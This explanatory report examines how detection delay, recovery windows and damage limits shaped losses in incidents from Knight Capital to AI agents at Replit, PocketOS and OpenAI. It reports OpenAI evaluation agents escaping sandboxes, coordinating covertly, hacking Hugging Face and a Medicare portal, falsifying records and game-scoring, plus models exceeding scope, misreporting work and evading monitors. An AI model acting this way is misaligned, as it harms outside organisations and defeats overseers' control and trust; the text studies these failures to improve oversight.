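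The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that a rollback would reverse database changes, but Lemkin seems at first to have believed the agent's claim that the deletion was irreversible, as did some journalists. Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion could not be reversed and cited the agent's logs as confirmation. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026) that the agent had "hallucinated", meaning it had generated a false statement. Replit has since made the agent search the documentation so that it gives users more accurate information.

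The deletion was reversible throughout, but Lemkin, who had to decide what to do, believed it was not. If he had accepted the agent's answer and started rebuilding the database by hand, the checkpoint would have been useless to him. He might also have let the recovery window close. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan now get seven days of history for a production database, so a customer who waited eight days to try a restore would be too late.

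An owner who wrongly thinks her data is lost can discover the mistake by trying to restore it. She should first copy whatever remains, because a rollback also discards any good work done since the checkpoint. Wrongly believing that an action can be undone is more dangerous, because she will take more risks and learn the truth only after something has gone wrong. In both cases, the agent that caused the loss is a poor source of advice. Its answer may be right, but she needs to check it against the provider's documentation or, better, a recovery she has already rehearsed.

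### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker. The software that harmed it on the morning of 1 August 2012 followed fixed rules and involved no AI, so an agent's judgement was not the cause. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading, reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

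Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

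In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few of its eight servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. The early stages of this rollout probably could not have exposed the mistake, because the programme that needed the flag had not begun.

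When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of these stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but they did so in only six stocks, for trades at least 30% away from the opening price.

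From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which one was causing the buildup. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm when the position passed it.

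Technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still present on those servers too, so further orders now activated it there. The old software had been harmless a week earlier only because nobody was sending it orders with the flag, and the rollback did not stop those orders. In the simple model, r would be negative for such a response, because it adds to the loss.

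Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians searched for a fix while the damage grew. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades without anyone having to understand them.

### Who had enough time

The table compares the time that detection and response took together with the recovery window for each of the main harms.

| Harm | Time until an effective response | Recovery window | In time? |
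|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS lost its database | About two days | At least two days, because of the offsite copies | Yes |
| Rental firms lacked their bookings on Saturday | About two days | Less than a day | No |
| Lemkin lost his database | No more than a day or so after he reported the loss | As long as Replit kept the checkpoint | Yes |
| Knight made unwanted trades | About 45 minutes | Almost none after each trade | No |

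PocketOS's agent did its damage 300 times faster than Knight's router, yet PocketOS recovered its data and Knight did not recover its money. The speed of an action determines whether anyone can interrupt it, but an owner can still undo a nine-second deletion afterwards if a copy survives. Knight had plenty of time to interrupt its router, but each minute of delay added trades it could not take back.

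### Faster detection

Earlier detection would have helped Knight most. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the emails in its monitoring, which would have given staff almost 90 minutes to act before the market opened. The SEC also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have shown that a few hundred orders were turning into millions, without anyone having to foresee the cause.

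At PocketOS, an instant alarm would have saved Crane at most ten minutes out of two days, because the deletion was already complete and the long wait came afterwards. An alarm also depends on someone who is awake, understands it and can act. Knight's senior staff saw the position growing from the start and did not stop it. Knight could have avoided relying on staff by having the alarm shut down the router automatically. It already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

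### Limits on the damage

A shutdown of this kind is most useful when it enforces a fixed limit. Knight's unwanted position grew to $6.65 billion, counting shares held and shares owed, in about 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, enforcing the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the router in less than a second. If Knight had then lost the same proportion of its position, about 7%, it would have lost roughly $140,000. A $2 million limit might have interrupted ordinary business too often, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million.

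Knight could have set such a limit by deciding how large a loss it could afford, without predicting that a technician would miss a server or that an old counter would no longer work. Its managers had instead responded to failures one by one. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. Knight then made changes to prevent that error but did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

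A limit works even when nobody is watching because it reduces L, the loss from an uncorrected failure, whereas an alarm can only raise q. In the first section's example, the tolerable failure rate was 0.9% when monitoring never caught a failure in time. If the owner spends the same amount on a limit that caps the loss at 100 instead of 1,000, the tolerable failure rate is 9%, even if she never notices a failure. The agent's speed makes no difference because the limit caps the total loss, however quickly it occurs.

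But a limit has to cover whatever causes the damage. Capping the size of each order would not have saved Knight, because the damage came from the number of orders. Some of its trading groups had limits on their positions, but these did not count orders that the firm had sent but exchanges had not yet filled. A cap of £50 per refund would have stopped the mail-order firm's agent from refunding £400 instead of £40, but the agent could still make a hundred wrong refunds of £50 each, so the owner also needs a cap on the daily total. Spending limits also do not contain the harm from sending someone's home address to a stranger.

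Narrow permissions limit the damage by ruling out whole kinds of action. If the PocketOS agent's token had allowed changes only to web domains, the agent might have broken some web addresses, but it could not have deleted the database. In an interview with IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommended leaving critical jobs, such as deleting dormant accounts, to a fixed script that uses specified credentials, carries out known steps and saves a file for undoing them. The mail-order owner could let her agent start such a script without giving it permission to delete customer records directly.

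Instructions do not cap damage in this way. Lemkin had declared a freeze, and Crane's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked, but both agents were technically able to disobey. Crane likewise argues that the API and the token system must enforce limits, because a written rule is only advice to the model.

### Longer recovery windows

Railway's main remedy was to extend its delay on deletions to the API and to backups. Before the change, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab had explained in an earlier post that the software schedules the deletion for a later time. Until then, the data still exists and the customer can cancel.

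The delay begins automatically, so nobody has to be watching when the agent sends its request, but someone must notice the deletion before the delay ends. Forty-eight hours may be too short for that. If an agent deletes a firm's database at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the delay expires at 5 p.m. on Sunday, and staff who return on Monday morning find nothing to restore. A 48-hour delay would have been long enough for Crane, who noticed within minutes. A firm that closes at weekends would need a delay of at least three days, and longer over a public holiday.

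A separate backup extends the window further, as long as the failure that destroys the original cannot also destroy the copy. In TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer says that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds and damaged the version history he could have used to restore them, because he kept it in the same project. The story comes from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so it is weak evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, William Baude was at lunch when Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, but he still recovered the files later through Dropbox, an online storage service.

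Keeping copies in several places may not be enough if one company controls them all. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted a large Australian fund's data, including copies in more than one region. The fund recovered its data from a backup with another company. Owners of agents can check permissions for the same weakness. If an agent's token can also erase the backups or cancel the delay on a deletion, the agent can remove the owner's chance to recover the data.

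Backups can also fail for reasons unrelated to where they are stored. The producers of a Swedish television competition lost the finished edit of a whole season shortly before broadcast, and their backup system failed too, so they had to start again from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats a newspaper's claim that an AI agent deleted the edit. The broadcaster blames human error, but the producers needed a working backup either way.

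No backup could have reversed Knight's trades, because other people now owned the shares or the money. For some actions of this kind, the owner can create a recovery window by delaying the action. The mail-order firm could hold its agent's emails for an hour and its refunds until the next morning, which would give the owner time to cancel them with little inconvenience to her customers. Knight could not delay its router's orders this way, because customers paid for quick trades at current prices. For an action that must happen immediately and cannot be undone, a limit on the damage is the only one of these remedies that works when nobody is watching.

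## Actions discovered late: the Hugging Face breach and the Medicare portal

Crane and Knight's managers saw within minutes that something was wrong. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and at least six weeks to learn that another agent had entered a restricted part of an Australian government website. In both cases OpenAI had been recording what its agents did, but it discovered the harmful actions only after they were over.

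### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of data as proof. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing such work. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and they used it to leave each other messages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

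OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them joined the unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

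Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had a task that was impossible as set. They used the board to work together on general ways to make the scoring program pass them. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

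The attack rested on a mistaken belief about scoring. Within hours the agents had worked out what data they needed to submit, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. The researchers think the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would not deter an agent that wants to know how it will be judged. Forecasting this attack would have required guessing the agents' false beliefs as well as their goals.

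The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. In less than 13 hours they went from running commands on one part of those systems to having administrator-level control over several parts. By Monday they had also downloaded four private code repositories.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, according to Dubach. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it ran a model with published weights on its own computers. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July without knowing whose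 agents were responsible.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of the problem two months earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the shared service asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. Around then, one OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

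On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found agents using the shared service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

A week later the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board. One OpenAI team had seen the old board in May and responders had identified it in June, but OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response did not know about it in early July, or know how much the communication between agents mattered.

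Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had treated the July crash much like an ordinary security fault, repairing the service and restarting the work. The repair removed particular flaws but did not change the agents' tendency to search for new ones. Stopping the June run would probably not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI did not launch the agents that carried it out until July. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to suspend these evaluations until it could contain them.

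Late discovery also made the agents more likely to misbehave. The research model that led the attack had been in training while the message board and the internet access existed. When an agent got around an obstacle and completed its task, training rewarded it. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as one of these training runs went on. The simple model in the first section treats p, the chance of misbehaviour, as fixed, but unnoticed misbehaviour during training can raise it.

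After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It discovered its agents' involvement through an alarm on 19 July about a different incident, an attack by ExploitGym agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, and found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its breach, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relies on unnamed sources, also reports that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained. OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its agents' involvement if they had not attacked its own systems.

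Most of what is known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) points out that the company set the terms of the outside review. Wijk and colleagues say their review did not cover the training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Their figures are good evidence of the attack's scale but cannot confirm OpenAI's explanation for its late response.

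### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that on 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was working on a question about public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When Medicare's statistics portal refused some of its requests, the model found a way around the refusals. It then ran commands in areas closed to the public, where it read internal files, saw credentials and saved files of its own.

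The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Officials also checked the agent's visits to three other government websites and found it had apparently used them normally.

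OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour because of the Hugging Face breach. It notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, officials check that mailbox only once a day and saw the message on 11 September, and the responsible minister was not told until 17 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agency Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion in New York on 23 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also show delays in Canberra.

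### Detection delay and disclosure delay

Disclosure delay follows detection delay and is the time that whoever discovered the action takes to tell those affected, or the public. In another case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

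| Case | Action | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 13 July; OpenAI: 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to discover that its agents were responsible. It then told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to detect the Medicare portal intrusion, depending on when in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. The dates for Anthropic's earliest breach show only the combined time for detection and notification, which was three to four months.

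Better monitoring can shorten the delay in detection, but the delay in disclosure depends on people who already know what happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Hugging Face had done so in July, when it published its account three days after cutting off an attacker it could not identify.

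For the people whose systems an agent has entered, delays in detection and reporting add up. OpenAI could stop its own agent, but it could not secure the Medicare portal or change any credentials stored there. The people who could heard nothing for 84 days. Hugging Face waited only two days because its own monitoring was effective, and it discovered the intrusion a week before OpenAI traced it. An organisation without such monitoring depends on the agent's developer to notice the problem and report it promptly.

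### Three ways an action stays hidden

A harmful action can stay hidden because nobody records it. If the mail-order firm's agent telephoned customers and nobody recorded the calls, the owner could not check later what it had promised them. There is little sign of this problem at OpenAI, whose investigators reconstructed what agents had done, and often their reasoning, as far back as April. Wijk and colleagues note, however, that their data omitted a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack. OpenAI's records also allowed it to find the Medicare intrusion about two months after it happened.

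In other cases, a record exists but nobody reads it in time, which is the best explanation for both of OpenAI's delays. The company already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and less on training and evaluations. Evaluation agents were supposed to be confined to sandboxes, which may have made monitoring them seem less urgent. If so, OpenAI chose where to monitor by forecasting where its agents could do harm, and the forecast was wrong. This would be an example of Croy's objection to Collingridge, that deciding what to monitor requires a prediction.

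The weeks before the Hugging Face attack also show that reading a record is not enough. The responders on 27 June had identified the message board and the route to other systems, but they did not treat these findings as a reason to stop. A person who sees misbehaviour but doesn't recognise its importance adds nothing to q, the chance of timely detection. For the Medicare portal, there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI looked at the record before August. Services Australia apparently learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email, although its portal had repeatedly denied the agent access.

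The agent may also conceal what it did. Agents in the ExploitGym evaluation tried hard to do this because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. It also found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, and the agents described their deceptions openly in their reasoning. Concealment therefore does not explain why OpenAI took nine days, though it may have made Hugging Face's work harder, since the company had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

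This evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators who rely on transcripts are most likely to miss the agents that falsified them best. An agent that can fake a command to deceive a scorer might also deceive a monitor that checks only commands. Nothing published about the Medicare agent suggests that it tried to hide its actions. The misconfiguration let Anthropic's models reach real organisations, but it does not explain why the earliest breach did not become public until 30 July.

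### What people could repair

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created in its own systems and began to rebuild the compromised parts. Replacing a stolen credential works because the system stops accepting the old one, but it does not undo anything the thief has already done with it.

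Private files are different, because replacing them does not make their contents secret again. The agents took Hugging Face's private code, read records of search queries, and passed some private data through public web pages, where others could in principle have copied it before anyone removed it. The damage to customers was limited. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests and their solutions. If those solutions spread, the tests will be less useful for measuring what later models can do.

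A long delay makes even the repairable harm worse. Hugging Face replaced its credentials within days. Australian officials might also have needed to replace the credentials that the model saw in their system, but they had no reason to until they read OpenAI's email, 85 days after the intrusion. If the credentials still worked, anyone who found them in OpenAI's records during that time could have used them. The government can delete the files that the agent left on its server, and the responsible minister has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected system.

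OpenAI cannot reverse a loss of trust the way it might restore data from a backup. Kwon apologised to the inquiry and accepted that the company had work to do to regain the trust of Australians, but an apology can at best compensate for the loss. Albanese, as quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*, was concerned about the intrusion and disappointed by how long OpenAI had taken to come forward. The company could have avoided the damage caused by that delay by sending a prompt message in August, however late it had discovered the problem.

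### Monitoring after the breach

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every case in which a model can use tools. The monitoring covers reasoning, actions and sequences of activity. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

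OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the assessment after studying the attack in detail, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. Even if the team is paged early, the agents may not be stopped quickly, as the failed automatic shutdown in September showed.

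The rule also depends on how many false alarms the monitor raises, a figure that OpenAI's technical report does not give. If one in a thousand agents set off a severe alarm by mistake, staff would have to investigate 20 false alarms in each batch of 20,000 agents. They might start to dismiss alarms as quickly as programmers approve routine requests.

Outsiders have found some of the other incidents. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The wiki's moderators had been deleting the agents' pages since June. According to Fortune, the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked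 to OpenAI had looked at the site, so the researchers inferred that the company probably knew and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI's monitoring or a tip was enough for it to stop the agents, and the long delay came afterwards, in disclosing what had happened.

Engadget describes two more cases from May, in which agents looked for weaknesses in a University of New Mexico digital library and in Data USA, a website of public statistics, after failing to get the data they were seeking. Neither attempt seems to have succeeded, although the first flooded the university's server with requests. OpenAI has since announced a framework for reporting such behaviour faster, and disclosed six more incidents at the same time. It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and expects this to take several more months.

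The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and it may keep rising even if the agents' behaviour improves. Anyone forecasting the behaviour of OpenAI's agents from the company's public record in early July 2026 would not have known about the wiki posts, the two attempts in May or the Medicare intrusion, all of which had already happened.

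## GPT-6.1 Astra: a release withheld after internal tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had done badly in internal tests. The company could instead have given the model to a few customers, monitored it and withdrawn it if it misbehaved. Whether shelving the release was wise depends on how well such tests predict what a model will do in use.

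### What OpenAI found

The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September. Most other reports draw on the Journal's, so their agreement adds little evidence. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users. OpenAI itself confirmed the decision on 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This wording does not rule out a later release.

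The details come from the Journal. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain found it hard to balance this persistence with staying within limits. OpenAI's long-horizon model had also been persistent and overstepped limits. Jain's quoted remarks include no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short.

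In the simple model, an agent that exceeds its instructions raises p, the chance of misbehaviour, and one that misreports its work lowers q, the chance that someone notices in time. Suppose the mail-order firm's agent emails 200 customers without permission, then reports that it has only drafted the messages. The owner has no reason to look in the sent folder. If p doubles and q falls from 0.95 to 0.90, with r still at 0.98, the expected loss more than triples. Monitoring is a poor substitute for a forecast when it relies partly on the agent's own reports and those reports have become less reliable.

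### The model OpenAI did release

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had limited access to the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, instead of withholding it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that this was the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore restricted the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it later to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that even the ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations.

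OpenAI had also tested the model among its own staff, beginning with a period of restricted use, and based the monitoring for customers on what it learned. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then review the action and let the task continue.

Yet OpenAI was relying on a monitor that had become less effective. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, was lower than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning contained incriminating information less often, and the model had more control over what it wrote there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

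Written reasoning helps a monitor because it can reveal an agent's purpose. If the agent writes that it isn't authorised to use a password but will do so anyway, the monitor can intervene before any harm occurs. Without that sentence, the monitor sees only a login, which may look like ordinary work. OpenAI expects many highly destructive acts to be recognisable from the actions alone, but finds that subtle misbehaviour can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. Without written reasoning, q may therefore stay high for acts such as deleting a database but fall for subtler ones such as misusing a password.

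Small changes in q have large effects when q is high. In the first section's example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the share of failures that go unnoticed and lowers the tolerable failure rate from about 13% to 7.6%. Monitoring also costs money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it monitors.

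OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway because it judged the model less likely to misbehave. That can be a sensible trade. If p halves, the owner in the example is better off with the new model as long as q stays above about 0.88. But she now depends more on the forecast of p, and monitoring was supposed to reduce that dependence.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast the model's behaviour directly. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses, so nothing the models did could affect a real system. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6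 Sol.

The main weakness of invented tests is that they contain only situations somebody has thought of. Replaying real work avoids this. But even a low rate produces many failures when a model is widely used. At 0.063%, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI also warns that its customers use the model differently from its staff, so it treats the result mainly as a forecast of behaviour in internal use.

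OpenAI's monitor detected misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. If GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the apparent improvement may come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. This probably does not explain all of the improvement, because the share of misbehaviour the monitor caught would have to be less than half as large for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a weaker monitor both lowers q and makes the measured p look better.

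Other tests gave very different failure rates, though they measured different things. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Apollo Research ran two of them.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target instead of doing a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed a simulated attack on outside software during a hacking task | UK AI Security Institute | 6.3% | 29.2% |
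| Falsified data in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in deliberately difficult office work | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Seriously misbehaved in replayed staff tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first two tests measured much the same thing, whether an agent given a very hard hacking task would attack something outside its assignment, but they ranked the two models in opposite orders. An owner who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected GPT-6 Astra to leave outside systems alone. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the institute's figures and notes that the institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the rate of such attacks in ordinary use should be lower.

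Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. In a version of the institute's test that did not mention whether internet use was allowed, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it misbehaved in two of 500. A forecast therefore has to account for both the model and the instructions users will write.

In the office tests, with the instructions that customers receive by default, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and leaked data in 4.5%, but took no destructive actions. A backup cannot repair most of the failures that remained. The tests were designed to provoke mistakes, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary work.

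Some behaviours are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) predict them by estimating the probability, however small, that each test request will produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of only recording whether it occurs. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so they can extrapolate from a small test to a large release. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. This improves considerably on counting clean runs, which ignores near misses. But the method covers only the behaviours someone has chosen to measure, and it assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones.

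OpenAI had limited evidence from actual use, the best check on any forecast, when it released GPT-6 Astra. In the replayed tasks, models reasoned about being graded or monitored almost as often as in real use, which suggests that the simulation was realistic. OpenAI also asked another model to pick the real run from each pair. That model chose the simulated GPT-6 Astra run 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. These comparisons support the method, but they do not establish that serious misbehaviour would be as common in real use as in simulation.

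### When a model recognises the test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. In the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in its reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. In Apollo's tests, the figure reached 50.6% when the model reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

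Suppose a model has passed 300 test runs, which would normally put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1%. If it recognised half of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 150 runs are informative, and the bound rises to about 2%. This is tolerable if the model recognises tests at random. If it recognises exactly those that tempt it to do something serious, the remaining runs provide no evidence about serious misbehaviour. Testers cannot easily tell which is the case, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it did. They also have less evidence when its reasoning becomes less informative.

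OpenAI checked for this by excluding every replayed task in which either model had mentioned being tested. GPT-6 Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the models' stated awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the UK institute's environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. It may have attacked targets because it believed they were not real. If so, the 29.2% figure would be a poor forecast of how it treats real targets, but the model could still be unsafe. The institute points out that models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

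### The September pause

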